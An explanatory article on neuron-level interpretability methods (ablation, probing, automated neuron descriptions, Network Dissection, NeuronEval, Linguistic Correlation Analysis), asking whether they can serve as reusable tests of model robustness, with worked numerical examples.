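# Neuron-level interpretability methods and their limits as tests of model robustness

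## Neurons, robustness and what a reusable test must do

Neuron-level interpretability is the study of what individual neurons in a neural network do. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of additions and multiplications. A neuron is a unit that holds one of the intermediate numbers. Researchers ask what a given neuron responds to, which neurons matter for a task, and how the output changes when they switch some of them off.

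A model that does well on ordinary inputs may still fail when the input contains a typo or an odd phrase, and its neurons might show signs of that weakness before anyone encounters the failure. In March 2026, however, Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán wrote in *SYNAPSE*, a paper on a framework of the same name, that earlier neuron-level methods mostly describe neurons, depend on one task or require retraining, which limits their use as reusable tests of a model's internal robustness. Judging that claim requires first clarifying "neuron" and "robustness", because papers in the field use both words for different things.

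### A feed-forward layer in numbers

Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes the vectors further (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The feed-forward step treats each token separately, and most researchers look for neurons there.

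Take a toy feed-forward layer with three neurons, and give it the vector (2, 1). Each neuron has two incoming weights. It multiplies the two inputs by these weights, adds the products and turns a negative sum into zero. With incoming weights (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the sums are 2, −1 and 3, so the three neurons take the values 2, 0 and 3. These values are their activations on this input. Each neuron also has outgoing weights, here (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1), which the layer scales by the activation and adds up:

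2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 2) + 3 × (1, −1) = (5, −3)

The Transformer adds this result to the incoming vector and passes (7, −2) to the next layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the same calculation as h = σ(xW_in)W_out, where x is the input vector, W_in holds the incoming weights, W_out holds the outgoing weights, and σ is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Many recent models add a gate, a second set of incoming weights whose result is multiplied by that of the first set, but a neuron is still one number per token.

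The toy layer has three neurons by the definition of Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, who count each intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer as a neuron. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word for a single output dimension of any component, so the layer's two outputs are neurons too. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, likewise mean the individual dimensions of a vector representation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the broader term "units", which can be neurons, channels of an image network or any other single number that a network computes from its input.

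Papers count neurons differently, so a statement such as "the top 1% of neurons" means little until one knows what the paper counted. BERT base, a language model from 2018, has 12 layers that each output 768 numbers per token, or 9,216 in all. The inside of a feed-forward layer is typically four times as wide, which gives 36,864 neurons. SYNAPSE ranks the layer outputs, but a table in the same paper lists the feed-forward total. The gap is wider for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts only the model's 229,376 feed-forward neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that four neurons are 3.19 × 10⁻⁸ of the total in the instruction-tuned version, which implies about 125 million neurons.

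### Switching a neuron off

Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation, usually at zero, and measuring what changes. Here is the toy layer on two inputs, first intact and then with one neuron set to zero.

| Input | Activations | Result | Result without neuron 2 | Result without neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 0, 3 | (5, −3) | (5, −3) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 2) | 1, 1, 3 | (4, −1) | (4, −3) | (1, 2) |

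Ablating neuron 2 makes no difference on the first input, because the neuron was already at zero, but it does on the second. The effect of an ablation depends on the input as well as the neuron, so researchers average it over many examples.

An early systematic form of this is representation erasure. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set one dimension of a word vector, one hidden unit or one whole word to zero and measured how much worse the model then predicted the correct label. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so that a larger L is a worse prediction, and let L′ be the same quantity after erasure. The importance of the erased part is the average over all examples of

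(L′ − L) / L

If erasure lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, L rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the importance is about 5.6. The paper's printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, but the scores in its tables follow the sign used here. Importance is negative when erasure lowers L. For example, one film review with the correct label "negative" included the phrase "a revelatory performance". Erasing "revelatory" gave a score of −0.90, which means that L fell by 90%.

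Li and colleagues trained small networks to recognize parts of speech, name types and other properties of words from 50-number vectors. With GloVe, a standard set of such vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions, and accuracy did not fall. Both dimensions tracked how common a word is, and the information needed for the tasks was evidently available in other dimensions. A high ablation score therefore shows how much one trained network depends on a unit, but not that the information exists only there. In the higher layers of the same networks, importance was spread more evenly, and removing any one unit did less harm.

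Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value. In the toy layer, neuron 3 has the value 3 on both inputs. Setting it to zero changes the result a lot, but setting it to its average, also 3, changes nothing. Zero ablation measures the neuron's whole contribution, whereas mean ablation measures only what its variation contributes. Researchers can also insert the neuron's value on a contrasting input, which is called counterfactual ablation or activation patching.

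The choice of replacement value matters more in some models than in others. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the performance drops from zero and mean ablation correlate at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Mistral and three other models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose neurons often have averages well away from zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the same set of language-related neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points with counterfactual ablation, 8.5 with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation. Under all three methods, these neurons mattered at least ten times as much for language tasks as for the others tested. That is enough to support a claim about specialization, but a test has to report the size of the effect, which here varies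 about threefold with the choice of replacement.

### Reading a label from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, while the model stays fixed. For the toy layer, a probe could compute the activation of neuron 1 minus twice that of neuron 2. The first input gives 2 and the second gives −1, so the sign distinguishes them. Real probes work the same way with thousands of activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that Bürger and colleagues trained on activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. After some preprocessing, it distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

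A successful probe shows that a label can be recovered from the activations. If the outgoing weights of neuron 2 were both zero, the toy probe would work exactly as before, although the neuron would have no effect on the rest of the network. This is why Zhang and colleagues class the causal evidence from probes as weak and treat probes as a way to shortlist parts of a model for later ablation. Sajjad and colleagues discuss a second risk, that a probe may memorize the task during its own training. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give the probe arbitrary labels and check that it does much worse. Training a probe takes much less compute than retraining a model, but it requires labeled examples.

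### Robust inputs, robust insides, stable explanations

Input robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs change through typos, noise, paraphrase or deliberate attack. Deliberate attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. Ablation robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when some of its neurons are switched off. Qin and colleagues, for instance, set chosen neurons to zero and measure the change in perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the perplexity afterwards divided by the perplexity before, so a score of 1 means that perplexity has risen tenfold.

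These definitions do not imply that a model robust to ablation is also robust to changes in its input, or the reverse. A model with two identical neurons that detect the same word can lose either one and still work, but if a typo makes one neuron miss the word, the other will miss it too. Another model might depend on a single neuron that handles typos well, so it would tolerate typos but fail if that neuron were removed. Whether the two kinds of robustness occur together in real models has to be tested by experiment, and measuring only the effect of ablation is not enough to find out.

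An explanation is stable if the method picks out the same neurons when the examples or the details of the procedure change. It can be unstable even when the model's behavior is steady. Li and Subramani tested stability on five models and six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the highest estimated importance, then looked for neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples. In the median case, these recurring neurons made up only 3.9% of an example's set. When they used whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of neurons, the figure was 88.6%. They also found that the neurons that two methods of estimating importance selected for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (the number of neurons in both sets, divided by the number in either) of 0.16. Still, on most tasks, ablating the few recurring neurons hurt performance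 far more than ablating the same number of random ones. An unstable list can therefore include neurons that matter for the task, but it is a poor basis for a score.

### Measuring input robustness from outputs

Researchers usually measure input robustness without looking inside the model. They change the wording or formatting of questions with known answers and count how many more answers are wrong. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did this with eight standard benchmarks, including multiple-choice exams, arithmetic and programming problems. They introduced typos, split and merged words, padded the prompts with spaces, quotation marks or newlines, added personas and emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. A change was acceptable if it preserved the correct answer and all necessary information. A language model judged samples of every kind of change,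 three experts also checked those most likely to distort the meaning, and 99.8% of the judged cases passed.

Every model lost accuracy when the questions were changed. Two leading models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning), lost 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively under the worst word-level change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, lost 21.6 points to padding. A single kind of change reordered the six open models compared in 63% of cases, so a ranking on the original questions is a weak guide to the ranking on slightly untidy ones.

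Romanou and colleagues also compute a brittleness score, the share of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four of its wordings and another in two of the four. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is 0.1875. Differences between wordings of the same question account for 0.125 of this, and the difference between the two questions accounts for 0.0625, so the brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or about 0.67. Most open models scored near one half, and the commercial ones scored above a quarter. These figures are upper limits because each model ran only once per wording, so some of the measured brittleness may come from randomness in the model's sampling.

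Brittlebench wraps around an existing evaluation program and can modify any text benchmark that the program supports. It works on commercial models whose internals are closed to outsiders. A neuron-level test needs access to those internals, so to justify that requirement it has to provide extra information, perhaps where a weakness sits in the model or a warning about kinds of input that nobody has tried yet.

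### Four requirements

A reusable robustness test is a fixed procedure that scores models the test's designers have never seen. The score is useful if the procedure meets four requirements: transfer, repeatability, relevance and comparability.

A test transfers if it runs on a new model without new labels, new training or manual choices. Many neuron-level methods don't meet this requirement. In the comparison by Sajjad and colleagues, visual inspection of neurons needs a person, and probing needs labeled data. Ablation needs neither, but somebody has to choose the replacement value and decide which neurons to remove together. Trying every combination is impossible in all but very small networks, so researchers use shortcuts that can miss important groups of neurons.

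A test is repeatable if it gives the same result when rerun with a fresh sample of inputs or a different random seed. The overlaps that Li and Subramani found show how easily a list of important neurons can fail to be repeatable. A summary score might be steadier than the list it is based on, but that needs checking in each case.

Relevance is the hardest requirement to establish. The score has to track failures on inputs that someone changed without consulting the neurons the test relies on. If a researcher uses a neuron ranking to build difficult inputs and then finds that the ranking predicts difficulty, the result is circular. A collapse in performance under ablation is not enough by itself, because ordinary users change a model's inputs, not its neurons. A finding that worse scores go with more errors on a benchmark like Brittlebench, across a set of models or inputs, would count as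 evidence.

A reusable test must give scores that mean the same thing in different models. Setting 1,000 neurons to zero removes 11% of the 9,216 layer outputs in BERT base but only 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.2 3B. Zero is also a more unusual value for a neuron in GPT-2 than in Llama. Tests based on outputs have the same problem. If a model answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly in every wording, and the remaining one in half of its wordings, its brittleness score is 0.50, about the same as the scores of open models that make mistakes far more often.

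*SYNAPSE* criticizes earlier methods for being descriptive, depending on one task and needing retraining. The first criticism concerns the relevance requirement, because describing what a neuron responds to doesn't produce a score that can be checked against the model's failures. Dependence on one task limits transfer, since a new task needs new labels, and comparability, since scores from different tasks share no common scale. The need for retraining also limits transfer. None of the criticisms concerns repeatability, so a method could address all three and still select different neurons with every new sample of inputs.

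## Describing what a neuron responds to

The simplest thing to find out about a neuron is which inputs activate it strongly. If those inputs have something in common, a researcher can describe them with a word or phrase, such as "positive reviews" or "dogs". This takes no retraining, and recent methods do it automatically for hundreds of thousands of neurons. It is also the clearest example of the work that *SYNAPSE* criticizes as descriptive.

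### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known neurons that researchers have described comes from a recurrent language model, which processes text one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. The running summary consists of 4,096 numbers, each of which is a neuron.

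Radford and colleagues then ran labeled reviews through the network, took the 4,096 values at the end of each review, and trained a probe to separate positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons toward zero. When they inspected the weights, one neuron stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its final value formed two separate peaks, one for each kind of review. A single threshold on that value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe that used all 4,096 values. They inferred that this one value contained nearly everything the network retained about sentiment. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), likewise credited the neuron with "almost all of the sentiment signal".

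"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" also reports reviews that the network wrote while its sentiment neuron was held at 1 or −1. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." Some negative reviews contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The paper prints five samples for each setting and no success rate, so the strength of the effect is unclear. Still, the samples show that the neuron influences the output, which its accuracy as a classifier could not show.

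Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, disputed the claim that the sentiment information is in one place. They removed the sentiment neuron from the probe's inputs and retrained the probe. Its accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short extracts from film reviews, went from 91.76% to 91.87%. A probe using only that neuron reached 88.52%. They also trained 1,000 probes on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of these beat the probe that used only the sentiment neuron, so plenty of information about sentiment was available elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the generated reviews, because Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the probe's inputs and left the network intact. When they trained a new copy of the network, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, but with the opposite sign, so a rule such as "high means positive"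 would have failed on the copy.

Their last experiment tests input robustness. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the SST test reviews, the accuracy of the probe on the final values of all 4,096 neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one added word did little harm, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. A probe that used each neuron's average over the whole review, instead of its final value, still scored 89.13% on SST with the added word. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from where in the review the probe took its values.

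The label "sentiment" doesn't indicate this weakness. A fuller description might have, since Radford and colleagues noticed that the neuron tracks the sentiment of the local text, which suggests that the last word could matter a lot. But researchers had to test altered reviews to learn that the loss was 40 points.

### Matching image units to labeled concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, systematically searches for descriptions of what each unit, or channel, in an image-processing network responds to. A channel responds to the same small pattern at every position in an image, so its output is a map of activations that shows where the pattern occurs.

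The method uses Broden, a collection of images in which every pixel is labeled with concepts from a list of about 1,200. It runs these images through the network and marks the regions where a channel's activation is among its highest. It then scores each concept by the intersection over union (IoU, or Jaccard index) of the marked region and the region with that label, which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. For example, if a channel is highly active on 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 120, and 80 pixels are in both, "dog" scores 80 / 140, or 0.57. If "grass" covers 300 pixels and shares 20 with the channel, it scores 20 / 380, or 0.05. The channel's description is the concept with the highest score, here "dog".

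The same labeled images work for any image network, so the method needs no new labels when applied to another one. But *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can find only concepts for which somebody has labeled pixels. It also ignores every activation below the cutoff. CLIP-Dissect, a 2023 successor, replaces the labeled pixels with CLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image.

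### Descriptions written by a language model

Also in 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the fixed list of concepts. They had GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 first received text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activations, and wrote a short description. In a separate step it received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

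average of (a − mean of a) × (p − mean of p), divided by (spread of a × spread of p)

Spread here means standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are no help.

Few descriptions scored well. Feldhus and Kopf report that only 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher, while Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count about 1,700. Both counts are less than 1% of the neurons.

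A description can score highly and still be seriously wrong. Huang and colleagues note that the correlation came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five that contained its highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron's activation is above zero only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the sample. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

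### Do the descriptions hold?

Huang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in the descriptions of 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. To find inputs that fit a description but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To find inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the description, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one matched.

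On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and 50% of the examples on which it fired fit the description. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real descriptions clearly contain information about their neurons. But these neurons were in the top 0.6% by OpenAI's measure, and among them a higher OpenAI score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). One neuron described as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday and in one about the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about shopping on Thursday.

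A neuron could match its description perfectly and still have no influence on the output, so the evaluation also included an intervention test based on activation patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The test replaces a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They applied this to groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though number neurons did somewhat better. A simpler method, choosing neurons that were active on the relevant words in the test sentences and inactive on the rest, worked far better in every case. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure produced 80% of the effect. So some neurons do matter for these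 tasks, but choosing neurons by their descriptions missed them. Even so, they never found a task in which altering a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

### Scores that miss wrong descriptions

Since then, researchers have asked which scores reliably distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes NeuronEval, a framework that expresses the evaluations from 19 studies in a common form. Each evaluation compares a neuron's activations on a set of inputs with a record of whether the described concept is present in each input. The studies differ mainly in how they calculate a score from this comparison.

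The paper illustrates the problem by scoring four descriptions of a neuron that responds to pets. It uses six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Recall: share of active images that fit | Precision: share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
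| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, only IoU is higher for "pet" than for every other label, because "animal", which is too broad, also has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, also have perfect precision.

NeuronEval tests a metric with two checks. The missing-labels check starts with the correct concept, deletes half of its labels at random and computes the score again. A sound metric should give a lower score because the concept has become too narrow. The extra-labels check adds the label to random inputs until twice as many inputs have it. The score should fall here too, because the concept has become too broad. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, for both real neurons and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

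Of 18 metrics, five passed, two were borderline and 11 failed. IoU, which Network Dissection uses, passed, and so did ordinary correlation. OpenAI used a version of correlation that draws half of the sample from a neuron's highest activations, and this version failed the extra-labels check. For real neurons, its score fell in only 60% of cases. Recall failed that check completely. This is a problem for studies that show people a neuron's most active images and ask whether the description fits, because they measure recall.

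Most failures occur because many neurons fire on only a tiny share of inputs, so a metric dominated by the remaining inputs barely changes when the concept does. Passing these two checks is a minimum requirement, because a metric that passes may still have other faults.

Better metrics can cost more. For example, computing a full correlation with human judgments requires people to label every image in the dataset, not just those that activate the neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this costs about $600 per description with three raters. They cut the estimated cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the raters' answers statistically.

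### Descriptions from a fresh sample

A neuron's description also depends on which images or texts the researcher uses. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng measured this dependence in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025) with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. From a dataset of images, they randomly drew 100 new datasets of the same size, in which some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They then ran the description method on each new dataset and recorded how often each neuron's most frequent concept came up.

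| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

The columns are three image networks. For ConvNeXt-Base, the concept Network Dissection chose most often came up in barely more than a quarter of the runs, and it took seven concepts on average to cover 90% of them. Which method is more repeatable depends on the network, so a researcher can't assume that a method that is repeatable on one network will be repeatable on another. These figures may overstate repeatability, because every resample comes from the same collection of images and a different collection could change the descriptions more.

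Yan and colleagues also derive how far a score can be off because of a limited sample. Let m be the number of images in which the neuron is active or the concept is present, or both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured IoU differs from its true value by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, which gives a margin of 0.04 when m = 1,000 and 0.14 when m = 100. A method that picks the best of 1,198 concepts must allow for a chance error in any of them by dividing δ by 1,198, which raises the margins to 0.07 and 0.23. Halving a margin takes four times as many images. Rare concepts have a small m even in a large dataset, so their scores are the least certain.

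### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are hard to capture in a single description because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of neurons. A description that covers only one of a neuron's concepts is too narrow, even if it closely fits the examples it was based on.

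In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose describing ranges of activation instead of whole neurons. By "neuron" they mean one dimension of a layer's output. For each class of text in a dataset, they selected the 30% of neurons with the highest activations. In GPT-2, the sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. This is weak evidence for polysemantic neurons, because the two kinds of review share most of their subject matter, and a neuron that responds to film talk in general would be in both sets. More usefully, they found that a neuron's activations on one class of text usually form a bell curve, and that the curves for different classes often have different centers.

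The NeuronLens method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations on a class and assigns the class the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ. Suppose a neuron's activations average 1.0 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 2.0 on sports news. The business range is then 0.5 to 1.5. To erase "business" from the model, NeuronLens sets the neuron to zero only when its activation is within this range, which leaves its activations on most sports articles unchanged. Earlier work on image networks had also split activations into ranges, by clustering them into a fixed number of groups.

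Haider and colleagues tested this on news articles in four topics, erasing one topic at a time. In a GPT-2 model trained for the task, they applied the method to half of the neurons in the next-to-last layer. Setting these neurons to zero on every input lowered accuracy by 87 points on the target topic and 16 on the others. Zeroing only activations within the ranges lowered it by 85 and 6 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, with 30% of neurons, both versions lowered accuracy on the target topic by about 93 points, but accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with whole neurons and 48 with ranges. Targeting ranges is evidently more precise than targeting whole neurons, but the 48-point loss on other topics shows how much the ranges still overlap. The method also needs labeled text for every concept, which the OpenAI method does not.

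### Why a correct description gives no robustness score

Suppose these problems were solved and every neuron had an accurate, stable description. Would that tell us how robust the model is? A typo or an added word changes the activations, and these changes then affect the output. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the change in the model's score for an answer that passes through one layer's neurons is roughly

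sum over all neurons of s × (activation on x′ − activation on x)

where s is the neuron's sensitivity, the amount by which the score changes when that neuron's activation rises by 1. A description concerns only the activations. At best, if it also holds for misspelled and otherwise altered inputs, it allows a prediction of the difference in brackets. It contains nothing about s.

A neuron can have the same correct description in two classifiers that differ in robustness. For example, two classifiers might both label a review as negative if its score is above 1, and both have a neuron that adds 3 to the score when it fires on "terrible" but doesn't fire on the misspelling "terible". Both correctly label a negative review that contains "terrible" and "refund". In the first classifier, nothing else adds to the score, so misspelling "terrible" lowers it from 3 to 0 and makes the label wrong.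 The second classifier has another neuron that fires on "refund" and adds 3, so the same typo lowers the score from 6 to 3 and the label stays correct.

A description of the "refund" neuron would have revealed the backup, but only together with the weights that connect both neurons to the output. Exact descriptions of all neurons plus all the weights amount to the model itself, and the way to learn how a model handles typos is then to run it on typos. There is also no obvious way to turn a set of descriptions into a score. The share of neurons with accurate descriptions measures how readable a model is, and none of the tests above relate that share to the model's errors.

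*SYNAPSE*'s criticism that earlier methods are descriptive therefore applies to this family of methods. Its criticisms about single tasks and retraining apply less well, because Network Dissection and the OpenAI method don't require a particular task or any change to the model's weights.

### Checking descriptions by intervention

One reply is to test descriptions by changing the neuron's activation. Feldhus and Kopf's survey describes evaluations that force a neuron to a high activation and check whether the output shifts as the description predicts. Fixing the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 was an early version. Such tests provide evidence about a neuron's sensitivity, which ordinary descriptions lack. But they don't show whether a typo would ever change the activation that much, or what the other neurons would do at the same time. Feldhus and Kopf found that most automated scores in 2025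 still measured only correlation, and they called for stress tests of descriptions on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) presents SIEVE, a method for image networks that intervenes on the input instead. The researchers first select neurons with a few activations far above their typical level. They then group the image regions that most activate each neuron and use CLIP to find candidate concepts for each group. An image generator produces new pictures of each concept, and the researchers measure how often these strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron in the ResNet-18 network, pictures of a "curly dense coat" did so 98% of the time and pictures of "small round beards" only 26%, so the researchers rejected the beard concept.

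In ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts activated their neurons in 86.29% of cases on average, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.01% for Network Dissection. Part of this lead may come from selection, because SIEVE filters out neurons without a clear response and rejects concepts that fail the same activation check it reports. The activation rate measures precision, the share of images fitting the concept that activate the neuron, so it can't show that a concept is too narrow. For example, "curly dense coat" would score just as well if the neuron responded to every kind of dog. The test also doesn't measure whether the network classifies the new images correctly.

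InterpScore, from Bocini's (2025) master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, comes closest to a robustness measure, at least in name. It averages a neuron's ratings for selectivity, causal impact, robustness and whether people recognize its concept. Bocini applied it to ten neurons in CLIP's image encoder, chosen for their high selectivity. Their selectivity scores barely differed, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002, while their InterpScores had a standard deviation of about 0.07.

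The robustness part compares a neuron's average activation on clean images of its concept with its average on altered ones. The alterations are either harmless, such as noise, or small adversarial changes to the pixels. Only images that people can still recognize count. If r is the altered average divided by the clean one, each kind of alteration gets a score equal to the smaller of r and 1/r, and the robustness score is the mean of those two scores. For example, a neuron that averages 4 on clean images, 3 with noise and 2 with adversarial changes scores 0.75 and 0.5, so its robustness score is 0.625.

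The noise score measures the neuron's stability, not the model's accuracy, and it can miss instability in the neuron. If noise silences the neuron on half of the images and doubles its activation on the other half, its average activation may stay the same, which gives a perfect score of 1.

The causal part measures how far the model's final output vector moves when the neuron is set to zero or doubled, which is closer to the missing sensitivity. But Bocini measures it on clean images and averages it with the other parts. Averaging just stability and influence gives the same score to a perfectly stable neuron with no influence on the output (1 and 0) and a moderately unstable, moderately influential one (0.5 and 0.5), even though only the second could pass a disturbance on to the model's answer.

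## Ranking neurons with a linguistic classifier

Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks all of a model's neurons by how much they help a probe recognize a chosen concept, such as "verb". This reverses the approach of neuron description, which looks for a concept that fits a given neuron. Dalvi and colleagues introduced the method on translation and language models, counting each dimension of a layer's output as a neuron. A ranked list seems more useful for testing than a phrase describing a neuron, because a researcher can alter the top neurons and measure what happens.

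### From labeled words to a ranked list

The method needs text in which every word has a label, usually its part of speech. Dalvi and colleagues labeled 20,000 sentences with automatic taggers, ran them through a model and recorded every neuron's activation on every word. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations. The probe has one weight for each combination of neuron and label, and training looks for the weights w that minimize

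−(sum of log P(correct label)) + λ₁ × (sum of |w|) + λ₂ × (sum of w²)

The first part shrinks as the predictions improve. The other two are penalties on large weights, a combination known as the elastic net. The λ₁ penalty pushes unhelpful weights to zero, so the probe relies on few neurons. On its own, it tends to keep just one of several neurons that carry the same information, and the choice can be random. The λ₂ penalty helps spread the weight across these neurons because it squares each weight, so one weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two weights of 1 add only 2 in total.

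The absolute value of a weight then serves as the neuron's importance for that label. Here are invented values for three neurons and two labels.

| Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Verb | 1 | 2 | 7 |

To merge the rows into one ranking, the algorithm takes the largest weights in each row until they make up a small share of the row's total. It then raises that share step by step to 100%, adding each neuron to the ranking when one of its weights is first included. Neuron 1 enters early because of nouns and neuron 3 because of verbs, while neuron 2 comes last. If the researcher had labeled only nouns and the weights in that row stayed the same, the order would be 1, 2, 3, and neuron 3 would drop from the top to the bottom even though the model hadn't changed.

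### Checking the list with the probe

Dalvi and colleagues checked their rankings by setting most of the probe's inputs to zero. For English parts of speech in a translation model, the probe was 93.5% accurate with all neurons, 69.8% with only the top tenth and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. The ranking therefore reflects which neurons this probe relies on. But when they trained new probes on the top or bottom tenth alone, accuracy was 89.1% for the top and 80.6% for the bottom, so most of the part-of-speech information was also available from the lowest-ranked neurons.

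These accuracies should be compared with a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag without using the model. This baseline was 91.6% accurate, only 1.9 points below the full probe, and it beat the probe in two of the twelve combinations of model, language and label set.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT and three other language models. BERT's word-embedding layer and 12 ordinary layers together have 9,984 neurons. The table shows the probe's accuracy when it could use only a fifth of these neurons. The last column gives the smallest set of top neurons with which a newly trained probe came close to full accuracy.

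| Task | All | Top fifth | Random fifth | Bottom fifth | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% | 400 (4%) |
| Word meaning categories | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 400 (4%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 66.8% | 1,000 (10%) |
| Detailed syntax | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% | 1,500 (15%) |

The ranking distinguishes useful neurons from the rest very well for parts of speech. For detailed syntax, the top fifth of neurons beats a random fifth by only four points, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to information being spread redundantly across the network. The number of neurons needed also differs between labels within a task. Interjections needed few neurons in every model, while plural proper nouns needed many more.

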